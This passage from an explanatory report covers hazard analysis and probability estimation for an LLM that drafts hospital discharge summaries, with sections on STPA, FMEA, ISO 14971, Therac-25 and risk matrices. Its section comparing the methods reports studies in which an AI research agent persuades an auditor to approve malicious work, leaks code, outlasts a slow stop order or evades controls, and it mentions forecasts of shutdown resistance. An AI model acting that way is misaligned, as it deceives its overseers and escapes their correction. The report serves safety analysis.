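- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur. In STPA, a "hazard" is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is closer to ISO's "hazardous situation" than to its "hazard", so a team that uses both STPA and the ISO standard needs to translate between their terms in its risk file.

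In the drafter's diagram, signing is a control action. The doctor might not sign, and the family doctor would then receive nothing. The doctor might also sign a summary that omits the anticoagulant, or sign before the pharmacist makes a final change to the medicines. Duration matters more for the hospital, which might keep the drafter running for weeks after reports of missing medicines.

A careful doctor might sign the faulty draft because the screen doesn't show which notes the software left out, so the doctor assumes that the model has read everything. Every component works as intended in this scenario, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies this kind of case as one that STPA can find. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) applies the method to doctors working with diagnostic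 software and looks for similar causes, including incomplete feedback and excessive reliance on the system.

### What each method finds and misses

No published study appears to have compared these methods directly on a medical LLM. The nearest evidence comes from radiotherapy and from studies of AI agents inside AI companies.

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 analyses, of which three quarters used FMEA and a tenth used STPA. One team applied both methods to the same radiosurgery service, which gives focused, high doses of radiation. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. The higher count isn't evidence that STPA is better, because a scenario is a finer unit than a failure mode and the counts don't show how many hazards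 only one method found.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an imagined LLM agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The analysis started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and found problems well outside the model. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers resisted. The agent might persuade a human auditor to approve a malicious solution. The memory reset might fail without anyone noticing, since nothing in the design confirmed that it had worked.

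These findings are useful, but the comparison favours STPA because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Almost any systematic second look would have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three methods to one scenario, a coding agent inside a generic AI company. STPA showed that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late because monitoring or decisions were slow. System-theoretic early concept analysis, a relative of STPA for early design documents, examines who is responsible for what. It showed that companies' published safety frameworks name someone who can widen the agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The functional resonance analysis method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can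 combine to create danger. It suggested that reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. It also showed that a new model can be introduced while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

The last two findings apply to the drafter. The hospital doctor reads a fluent draft before looking at the record, and may not look at the record at all. When the supplier replaces the foundation model, doctors will still be watching for the old model's mistakes.

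Carlucci and colleagues' study is limited because they worked from public documents and could not observe daily practice. The functional resonance method they used assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it would miss an agent that deliberately evaded them. The researchers set aside FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP on theoretical grounds without running them, so the study does not show what those methods would have missed.

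Their objection that FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components is too strong for hospital practice. Radiotherapy teams include human steps in their process maps, and an FMEA of the drafter that included the doctor's review as a step would surely have a row for "doctor misses an omission". It would be less likely to cover why the doctor missed it, and STPA's questions about feedback help with that.

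Where the team draws the boundary of the analysis may matter as much as the method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) criticises traditional methods for working within boundaries set in advance. If the analysis of the drafter stops when the hospital sends the summary, it will not cover how the family doctor uses that summary, whichever method the team chooses.

A reasonable plan for the drafter would use FMEA for the workflow, HAZOP for the medication list, STPA for the doctor's review, and fault trees for the few harms that could be fatal.

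### Whether the list can end

No device's list of hazards is complete. In the radiotherapy review, FMEAs of radiosurgery produced between 99 and 409 failure modes. Some of that spread reflects real differences between clinics, but much of it probably comes from how finely each team divided the work. Hindmarsh and colleagues also include a team that repeated its analysis of another treatment. The first round had 25 high-risk items, and the second had 20 different ones. Some of this turnover is unsurprising, because the team defined "high-risk" as the top fifth of its ranking, so other items would move up once it had dealt with the first set. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same sources. ISO 14971 allows for this by keeping the analysis open after release.

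The stronger claim about LLMs is that the list of hazards has no natural end. Each method normally has a stopping point. FMEA ends with the last step on the map, HAZOP when the team has tried every guide word on every function, and STPA when the team has asked the four questions about every control action. For an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein at a set rate, the entries are quite specific by then. Engineers can test an entry such as "delivers at twice the set rate", and doctors can judge it.

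The drafter's analysis reaches the same stopping points, but one of its rows will be "draft omits important information". If the team leaves that row whole, the list ends, but the row covers both a missing anticoagulant and a missing date for removing stitches. If the team splits it, there will be rows for each drug, for allergies, for pending test results, and for a dose that is right for most people but wrong for this patient's kidneys. Every new row could be a real case with its own severity, and the product's design doesn't show where to stop.

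Ordinary devices are also used on an endless variety of patients and in an endless variety of circumstances, but their errors are usually simple to describe. A thermometer reads too high or too low, so the team can work out what the largest error would do to the most vulnerable patient. Errors in a paragraph of text don't fall on a scale like this.

In ISO 14971's terms, the list of hazards for a large language model can be quite short, because "incorrect information" and "missing information" cover most of them. The problem is that the list of events and hazardous situations that follow from these hazards is open-ended. The standard requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm from each hazardous situation.

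How completely a product's hazards can be listed depends on the product. When a model drafts a discharge summary, it can omit or alter a drug in the patient's record or add one that isn't there, so a program can check the whole medication list. The account of the hospital stay can be wrong in far more ways. For a general chatbot, even the users and tasks are not known in advance. This may be the best argument for narrowing a product's intended use, since each restriction rules out some hazards.

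Testing can't show that the list of errors is complete either. If an error of the kind Sun and colleagues found occurred in one report in 60, a team reading 50 reports would have a 43% chance of seeing none. Reading drafts until new kinds of error stop appearing is a reasonable way to find common errors, but not rare ones. The drafter's team would do better to give separate rows to omissions that could kill, such as anticoagulants, insulin, allergies and unreported cancer results. It could keep the broad row for everything else and note in the risk file that this row represents cases nobody has listed.

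## Estimating the probability of harm

The drafter's hazard list now has a row for missing anticoagulants, and the next step is to estimate how often that hazard will lead to a stroke. The standard mentions incident reports, tests and expert opinion as sources for this estimate. Its companion guide, ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), adds calculation, simulation and reliability figures. The guide recommends combining several kinds of evidence and relying on expert opinion alone only when nothing else is good enough.

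### How device makers reach a number

The guide's worked example is a live wire under the cover of an electrical device. A user faces mains voltage only if four things happen:

- cracks damage the insulation (1 in 100)
- the insulation falls off the wire (1 in 10)
- the user connects the device and turns it on (1 in 10)
- the user removes the cover (1 in 10)

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. Even if the hazardous situation occurs, the user might not touch the wire. ISO puts the chance of discomfort at 1 in 10, of a burn at 1 in 100 and of death at 1 in 1,000, so P2 has a different value for each harm. Multiplying P1 by the P2 for death gives a probability of death of 1 in 100 million.

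Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the events are independent. If cracked insulation also made the device cut out, users would open the cover more often to see what was wrong, and the real probability would be higher.

A probability also needs a denominator. Manufacturers may count harm per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population, and the choice can hide a problem. Suppose the drafter's team tests 300 summaries and 30 of the patients take an anticoagulant. The test provides some evidence about patients in general but very little about those 30, who could have a stroke if the summary omits the drug.

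The team also has to decide which version of the product to assess. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk a product would pose without a control that is always part of its design. If ordinary software always copies the medication list, the team should estimate the drafter's risk with that copying in place. The arithmetic is easier to follow for a simpler version, in which the model writes the whole summary and the doctor's review is the only check.

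### What the standards require when there is no number

Clause 5.5 of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to estimate the risk of every hazardous situation. If the probability of harm cannot be estimated, they must instead list the possible consequences for use in later steps. The 2007 edition had the same rule under a different clause number. Clause 5.5 does not explain when a probability counts as impossible to estimate, and it does not tell manufacturers to assume that harm is certain.

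Under the companion guide, a team that can estimate only one of P1 and P2 can set the other to 1. This is useful when the known probability is so low that the risk is negligible even then, or so high that the risk plainly needs reducing. If the team doubts its estimate, it can give a broad range or show that the probability is "no worse than some particular value". If it has no estimate, it judges the risk by severity alone, using criteria it wrote into the plan beforehand. Its controls should then focus first on preventing the hazardous situation or stopping it from causing harm, and only then on making the harm less severe.

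Given good data, ISO wants a quantitative estimate. Without them, it prefers the judgment of experts in words to a number with high uncertainty.

The guide lists software failure among the probabilities that are hard to estimate, along with sabotage and poorly understood new hazards. Software failure is hard to estimate because software does not wear out. Wire insulation cracks through physical processes, so an engineer can test a thousand wires and count the failures. ISO calls this a random fault. A software bug is a systematic fault, which causes a failure whenever a particular combination of conditions arises and otherwise stays hidden. One of ISO's examples is a database whose designers never decided what should happen when it is full. Every copy of the program has the same fault, so testing a thousand copies under the same conditions is no better than testing one. Because there is no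 agreed way to put a probability on systematic faults, ISO advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them, and allows manufacturers to presume that more rigorous development leaves fewer faults.

IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing medical device software, went further. Under its 2006 edition, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail when deciding how strict the development process had to be. Some people took this to mean that harm was certain, and Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* calls the 100% assumption one of the most misunderstood statements in the field. The assumption applies only to the software failure, and the other events in the sequence keep their own probabilities. For the drafter, the team would assume that the model leaves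 the anticoagulant out of every draft, but doctors would still catch some of the omissions.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced a "risk-based approach" to the classification. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces the resulting decision tree, which classifies software by whether its failure can create a hazardous situation, whether the risk is still unacceptable after counting controls outside the software, and how severe the injury could be. The likelihood of software failure is not a criterion. The amended standard's explanatory annex keeps the old assumption, advising manufacturers to set the probability of software failure to 1 and to use estimates for the other events where available.

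The drafter would probably be class C, the strictest. Doctors' review counts as a risk control outside the software, but doctors miss some errors, and an omitted anticoagulant can kill a patient. The class determines how much development work and documentation the software needs, while ISO 14971 still governs whether the risk is acceptable.

An LLM fits this scheme awkwardly. It has systematic faults, but its output also varies at random, and it makes mistakes often enough for testers to count them. They will almost never see a bug that occurs once in ten million uses, but they will soon see an omission that affects one draft in fifty. The usual reason for not estimating a probability is therefore weaker for an LLM than for ordinary software, though making up a number is just as dangerous.

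### The Therac-25

The best-known case of made-up software probabilities involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied much more on software to do this.

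AECL completed a safety analysis in 1983, using a fault tree. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The figures therefore did not account for the bugs that later injured people.

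Two of those bugs are clear examples of systematic faults, present from the start but triggered only under certain conditions. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. Part of the software did not register corrections made within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, so the patient received a far stronger beam than intended. At Yakima, Washington, a counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped a safety check.

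After a 1985 accident in Ontario, AECL suspected a small switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and announced that the new version was at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses in Tyler and Yakima happened after this change.

The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its machine before its first accident. Unlike the fault tree's numbers, that record was real evidence, and we can calculate its strength with simple arithmetic.

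### What a clean test proves

Suppose a device fails at a true rate p and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

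The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the Tyler clinic, 500 uneventful patients ruled out an accident rate above roughly 1 patient in 170, but they could not support an estimate anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 billion.

Suppose the drafter's team tests 300 summaries and finds no critical omissions, which are omissions that could seriously injure the patient if nobody caught them. The upper bound on the rate of such omissions is 3/300, or 1%. For this calculation, the hazardous situation begins when the doctor receives a draft with a critical omission, so P1 depends only on the model and the team can measure it before release. P2 then includes the chance that the doctor misses the omission, and the product of P1 and P2 is unchanged.

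If doctors miss 30% of critical omissions and 5% of the missed ones harm the patient, P2 is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. At 100,000 summaries a year, the bound is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 15 harmed patients a year.

Fifteen is the highest number that the test did not rule out, and the true number could be zero. To show at most one harm in 100,000 summaries, the manufacturer would need to show that P1 is below about 0.00067, which takes about 4,500 tests without a failure (3/0.00067).

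The result depends heavily on what the team knows about P2:

| What the team can support | P2 | Upper bound after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed to show at most one harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it sets P2 to 1 | 1 | 1,000 harms a year | 300,000 |
| Doctors miss 30% of critical omissions | 0.30 | 300 harms a year | 90,000 |
| Doctors miss 30%, and 5% of those cause harm | 0.015 | 15 harms a year | 4,500 |

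A study of how doctors review drafts is therefore as useful as a very large amount of model testing. The team could plant omissions in drafts, give them to doctors under realistic time pressure, and count how many drafts they sign without correcting the omission. The estimate would be uncertain. If doctors missed 30 of 100 planted omissions, the true miss rate could plausibly be 40%, which would raise the bound from 15 harms to 20.

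The 5% estimate is harder to support because the probability depends on the drug, the patient and the family doctor. For a missing appointment date, 5% would be far too high.

The reviewers who score the tests can miss omissions too. If they missed 30%, as the doctors in the example did, 300 clean results would count as only 210 and the bound would rise to 21 harms. Reviewers therefore need more time and better access to the record than a doctor on a busy ward.

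Even a good product may not pass a test that allows no failures. If the drafter's true failure rate were half the permitted maximum, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 4,500 tests without a failure. If one failure is allowed, establishing the same bound takes about 7,100 tests. The manufacturer has to set the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before it sees any results. If it keeps testing until the figure looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

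### Measured error rates

Published studies show how often LLMs make mistakes in clinical text, though few of their numbers can go straight into P1.

The most useful study is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), published in npj Digital Medicine. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software for writing clinical notes. The team had an LLM write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. Clinicians then checked every sentence of the notes for fabrication and every sentence of the transcripts for omission. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

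| | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of fabrications) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last row, calculated by simple division, gives a very different impression from the percentages. A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but errors add up over a note of about 29 sentences. Fabrications were more likely than omissions to be serious, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, which supports putting omission at the top of the drafter's hazard list.

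Some of the 18 combinations were early attempts, so the averages are worse than a finished product's would be. One change to the prompt cut major omissions by more than half. Consultations are also shorter and tidier than a hospital record. If the drafter did no better than the average, a test of 300 summaries would find about 190 major omissions, enough to estimate the rate directly. The zero-failure bound is for narrower and rarer errors, like a missing anticoagulant in a product that already works well.

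Other figures vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies, in which fabrication rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

Some of that spread comes from the models and tasks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives rates of 23–25% for models, some of them small by current standards, that summarised reports on clot removal after a stroke. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* covers a harder task, recommending stroke treatments. Several model instances working together had a mean fabrication rate of 20.6%, against 33.6% for a single model, and a mean omission rate of 24.5%,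 against 38.5%.

The rest of the spread in reported error rates comes from what the researchers counted. A study can report errors per sentence, per fact or per document, and the same notes would give three different rates. The drafter's manufacturer should therefore not use a published percentage that has no stated denominator.

Many studies report scores instead of rates. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated notes from 1 to 5. LLM notes averaged 4.06 for patient safety, and physicians' notes averaged 4.50. On completeness, 8% of the ratings of LLM notes were a 2, compared with 2% for physicians' notes. This is good evidence that the LLM's notes were somewhat worse, but a score of 4.06 can't be converted into a probability of harm.

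Results with no errors are also easy to overinterpret. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found only two that measured fabrication or error rates. One reported no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. By the calculation above, that result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to 5%.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

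Each test in the zero-failure method records only whether an error occurred, so a draft that got the anticoagulant right by luck counts the same as one that was certain to get it right. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response. An analyst can estimate it by running the same query many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one, and the danger when a model answers many queries comes mostly from those few.

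The method then extends the pattern among the worst queries to a larger number of queries:

1. Take a small test set, say 1,000 queries, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, predicts that these points lie close to a straight line.
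4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use. With 1,000 test queries, the top score represents one query in 1,000. Further along the line is the score to expect from the worst query in 100,000.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to elicit instructions for making them. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual results on up to 90,000. The forecast for the single worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

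The direction of the error matters for safety because a forecast that is too low makes the risk seem smaller than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would contain the target text. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because small probabilities add up over many attempts. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The forecasts were much closer in a separate test that used multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown.

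To test the drafter, the team could have it summarize each of 1,000 patient records 100 times and use a program to check each summary for the anticoagulant. If the model omits the drug in 2% of drafts for a particular record, a single draft would probably not show the omission, but 100 drafts very likely would.

How much this helps depends on where the failures come from. Two drafters might each omit the drug in one draft out of 2,000. The first has the same chance of omission on every record, so drafting 1,000 records 100 times each would produce about 50 omissions, enough for a good estimate. The second always fails on one unusual type of record, which makes up one record in 2,000, and never fails on any other. The same test would then have a 61% chance of producing no omissions. The ten highest scores would not reveal the problem either, because the other records are not close to failing.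 Finding systematic errors requires records from more patients, and more varied ones, rather than more drafts of the same records.

Jones and colleagues did not test clinical text, and their largest forecast covered a thousandfold increase in queries. They assumed that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. A tenfold uncertainty is too wide to show that a product meets a limit of one harm a year, but it can distinguish a product that might harm one patient from one that might harm a thousand, which is often what a team needs to know early in development.

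### The argument that no estimate is possible

A sceptic could accept all the arithmetic and still say that it does not apply to language models. The argument has four premises:

1. A probability describes a fixed population of inputs, and an LLM that accepts any text has none.
2. The failures come in clusters, so tests are not independent.
3. Some users search for failures on purpose, so failures in use will be more common than in tests.
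4. The model changes, so a measured rate soon describes a product that no longer exists.

According to this argument, any figure for P1 is meaningless, and manufacturers should judge every LLM risk by severity alone. Each premise is partly true, but some weaken the case for estimating P1 more than others.

The missing population is a serious problem for a general chatbot but mostly not for the drafter, whose inputs are the records of adults discharged from particular hospitals. The team can draw a random sample of last year's records, which are as real a population as the users of an infusion pump.

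The estimate applies only to the population it was measured in, though. Suppose the model leaves out a critical fact in 2% of stays that involved three wards and in 0.1% of other stays. With the same software, the overall rate is about 0.2% in a hospital where 5% of stays involve three wards, and about 0.7% in one where 30% do. If the manufacturer reports the two rates separately, rather than only the average from its test site, each hospital can work out its own overall rate.

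Errors also cluster. In the study of clot-removal reports, two details, the side of the blocked vessel and the vessel that the doctors reopened, accounted for about three quarters of all fabrications. Statisticians have long had a correction for tests that resemble each other. Suppose the 300 summaries come from 30 wards, ten from each, and errors in summaries from the same ward have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 tests then give only as much information as about 107 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%, or from 15 harms a year to 42. The team can still calculate a bound this way, but it has to guess the correlation or measure it, and it can't measure it from a test with no failures.

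The same problem is harder to solve if P1 and P2 are not independent. The model may tend to make the omissions that doctors are also likely to miss, such as a drug that appears once in an old note. If doctors miss 60% of those omissions instead of 30%, the number of harms doubles. The team would have to test doctors with omissions that the model really made, because invented ones would not reveal this.

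The sceptic is right about deliberate probing. A company that tests only ordinary queries learns little about the risk from someone who rewrites a request until it works. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt gives a person who tries 3,000 times a 95% chance of success. Jones and colleagues can forecast the effect of repeated attempts, but they did not test attackers who learn from each refusal. ISO already lists sabotage and tampering among the events whose probability is hard to estimate, so it is sensible to assume that a determined attacker will succeed and to judge the risk by severity. Few doctors have a reason to attack their own discharge summaries, so this affects one or two rows of the drafter's risk file, but it could be the most important part of the file for a public chatbot.

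Changes to the model limit how long an estimate stays valid. The upper bound of 1% applies to one model with one prompt, and Asgari and colleagues' results show how much a new prompt alone can change the rate. The team could ask the supplier for a fixed version and test again before accepting a new one. Sampling after release would show whether the rate was drifting.

If a doctor needs 15 minutes to check a summary against the record, repeating the test on 4,500 summaries takes 1,125 hours, or more than six months of full-time work, for every new version. A program can check for a missing anticoagulant in seconds, so the manufacturer can re-estimate that risk each time. It will probably have to accept a much looser bound on the probability of errors that only a doctor can recognise.

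## Severity and the risk matrix

The upper bound of 15 harmed patients a year counts a patient who needed a few days in hospital the same as one who died. ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to write their own severity scale. Its companion guide gives an example with five levels: negligible (inconvenience or passing discomfort), minor (temporary injury that needs no treatment), serious (injury that needs treatment), critical (permanent injury) and catastrophic (death).

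A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to cover every outcome considered possible, usually in three to eight bands. The bands can be words such as "remote", rough frequencies such as once a year at one site, or numerical ranges. ISO 14971 doesn't require a matrix.

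### A matrix for the drafter

Suppose the drafter's team merges the two mildest severity levels and scores both severity and probability from 1 to 4. Probability is the chance of harm per summary, and the second column converts it to patients harmed per year at 100,000 summaries a year.

| Probability of harm per summary | Patients a year | Minor (1) | Serious (2) | Permanent (3) | Fatal (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
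| Frequent (4): 1 in 1,000 or more | 100 or more | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Probable (3): 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Occasional (2): 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Remote (1): below 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The team multiplies the two scores, and under its plan any risk that scores 6 or more needs control.

### One omission, several severities

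Now suppose that 1,000 signed summaries a year leave out a medicine. In most cases nothing happens, because the medicine was a vitamin tablet or the patient carries on taking it from the box at home. But 80 patients suffer minor harm, 12 need treatment, 3 are left with permanent injuries and 2 die. The team could score this in several ways:

| Method | Probability | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
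| All omissions, typical harm | Frequent | Minor | 4 |
| All omissions, worst harm | Frequent | Fatal | 16 |
| Each harm with its own probability | Probable | Minor | 3 |
| | Probable | Serious | 6 |
| | Occasional | Permanent | 6 |
| | Occasional | Fatal | 8 |

The sound method is to score each harm separately, with its own P2 (the probability that the hazardous situation leads to that harm). Scoring only the typical harm gives a result that needs no control, although two people die every year. If only the worst harm is used, the score is the highest in the matrix, which treats even a forgotten vitamin tablet as potentially fatal.

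For a live wire, engineers know roughly how often a shock burns and how often it kills. For a medicine missing from a model's draft, the chance of each level of harm depends on which medicines the model tends to omit and which patients were taking them. Leaving out low-dose aspirin may make no difference to one patient but cause a fatal clot in another who had a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) put in last week. To judge severity, whoever scores the test errors needs the patient's record as well as the draft.

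Harm can also come long after the error. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, warns that omissions such as an unrecorded allergy can be as dangerous as false statements, and that staff may copy an error from one document into the next. An unrecorded penicillin allergy could cause no harm for years, until a doctor prescribes penicillin.

Giving each dangerous omission its own row helps the team choose controls, but it can also hide the total risk. If the two deaths a year come equally from four drugs, each drug's row shows half a death a year. That rate counts as remote and the harm as fatal, which scores 4, so none of the four needs control. The review of overall residual risk might catch this, but by then the design is finished. It is safer to score the group as a whole and use the separate rows only for choosing controls.

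### How matrices get the order wrong

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations were using matrices in areas from terrorism to highway construction, with little research on whether they improved decisions. The risk management writer Julian Talbot quotes Cox's estimate that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than 10% of random pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. In the drafter's matrix, 12 and 90 patients a year are both "probable".

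A matrix can also rank a larger risk below a smaller one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated on a matrix from an older US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the small spills are rated negligible in severity and the big one marginal or worse, so the weekly leak ranks higher. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

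The drafter's matrix has the same problem. Suppose that missing antibiotics make 11 patients a year ill for ten days each, a loss of 110 days of health. This risk is probable and serious, so it scores 6 and needs control. Missing steroid tablets, which can kill a long-term user who stops suddenly, cause 0.9 deaths a year. If each patient who dies loses ten years of life, the loss is about 3,285 days a year. The steroid risk is remote and fatal, so it scores 4 and the team accepts it, although it is about 30 times larger than the antibiotic risk.

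The arithmetic is part of the cause, because the scores are ordinal and show only the order of the levels. A fatal harm is not four times as severe as a minor one, and the team could have labelled the levels 1, 3, 10 and 100 and got a different ranking.

Krisper's conclusion that any arithmetic on ordinal scores lacks a mathematical basis is too strict for some scales. Most of the drafter's probability bands are ten times the band below, so their scores behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The standard hazard analysis for cars adds logarithmic scores. Adding the drafter's scores would give both risks a 5, which is better than ranking them in the wrong order but still hides a thirtyfold difference.

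FMEA often multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection. Krisper objects that easy detection can greatly reduce the combined score without changing the hazard. This objection is slightly overstated, because detection lowers the probability of harm if someone acts on it. But a team that assumes doctors will reliably spot omissions could rank a fatal omission far down its list of risks.

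*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) scores attacks on a healthcare system built around an LLM by multiplying likelihood and impact, each rated from 1 to 5. An impact of 1 means no clinical harm, and 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. A rare attack that could kill therefore scores 5, the same as an almost certain attack that causes no clinical harm. The paper bases each likelihood on a specific sequence of attack steps, which makes the scores easier to challenge. However, it scores each risk by its most feasible route alone, so a risk with six easy routes scores no higher than a risk with one.

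Krisper recommends replacing matrices with ranges estimated in real units and combined by simulation. Cox instead recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments built into them. Talbot agrees with this advice but criticises the poorly defined consequence table in Cox's paper. Better definitions would make raters more consistent, but they wouldn't fix the antibiotic and steroid example, where every band already has exact limits. The drafter's team could keep the matrix as a display if the risk file also gives the estimate behind each score, such as "12 patients a year, plausibly 5 to 30", and the team ranks its risks by those estimates.

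### The NHS matrix and AI note-taking tools

England's National Health Service (NHS) has its own clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their systems. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, both cover only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users. A software device that forms part of a health IT system, as the drafter would, has to meet DCB0129 as well as device law. The manufacturer must give hospitals its safety case report but can keep its ISO 14971 file private.

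The usual matrix appears in the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A rating of 1 needs no action, and a 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and 4 and 5 are unacceptable. Users look up the rating instead of multiplying severity by likelihood. This avoids the false arithmetic, but very different risks can still get the same rating. For example, a negligible chance of several deaths and a near-certain minor upset to one patient both get a 3.

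"Very low" likelihood means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, and "very high" means certain or almost certain, but the definitions leave open whether this applies to one use or to a year of use. If the drafter causes 15 deaths in 100,000 summaries, the likelihood is very low for any one summary, while at least one death a year is almost certain. The death of one patient is "major", so the rating is 2 if likelihood is judged per use and 5 if it is judged per year. Severity is similarly ambiguous. One faulty draft would normally kill one patient at most, but a fault in the product could kill several, which counts as "catastrophic".

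A year is a better basis for the rating than a single summary, because the hospital is deciding whether to run the product, not whether to accept one draft. A large hospital would then get a worse rating than a small one using the same software, so the hazard log should also record the rate per summary.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It advises hospitals to:

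- appoint a clinical safety officer
- make sure that the supplier has completed DCB0129, and ask for its safety case report
- write their own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan under DCB0160
- make sure that users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it

The guidance lists missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed output as clinical hazards. One of its examples is a tool that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. But it suggests no likelihood or severity for any of these hazards, and NHS England is still preparing the template hazard logs. Two hospitals could buy the same tool and put "missing critical information" in different cells of the risk matrix only because of the wording of the bands.

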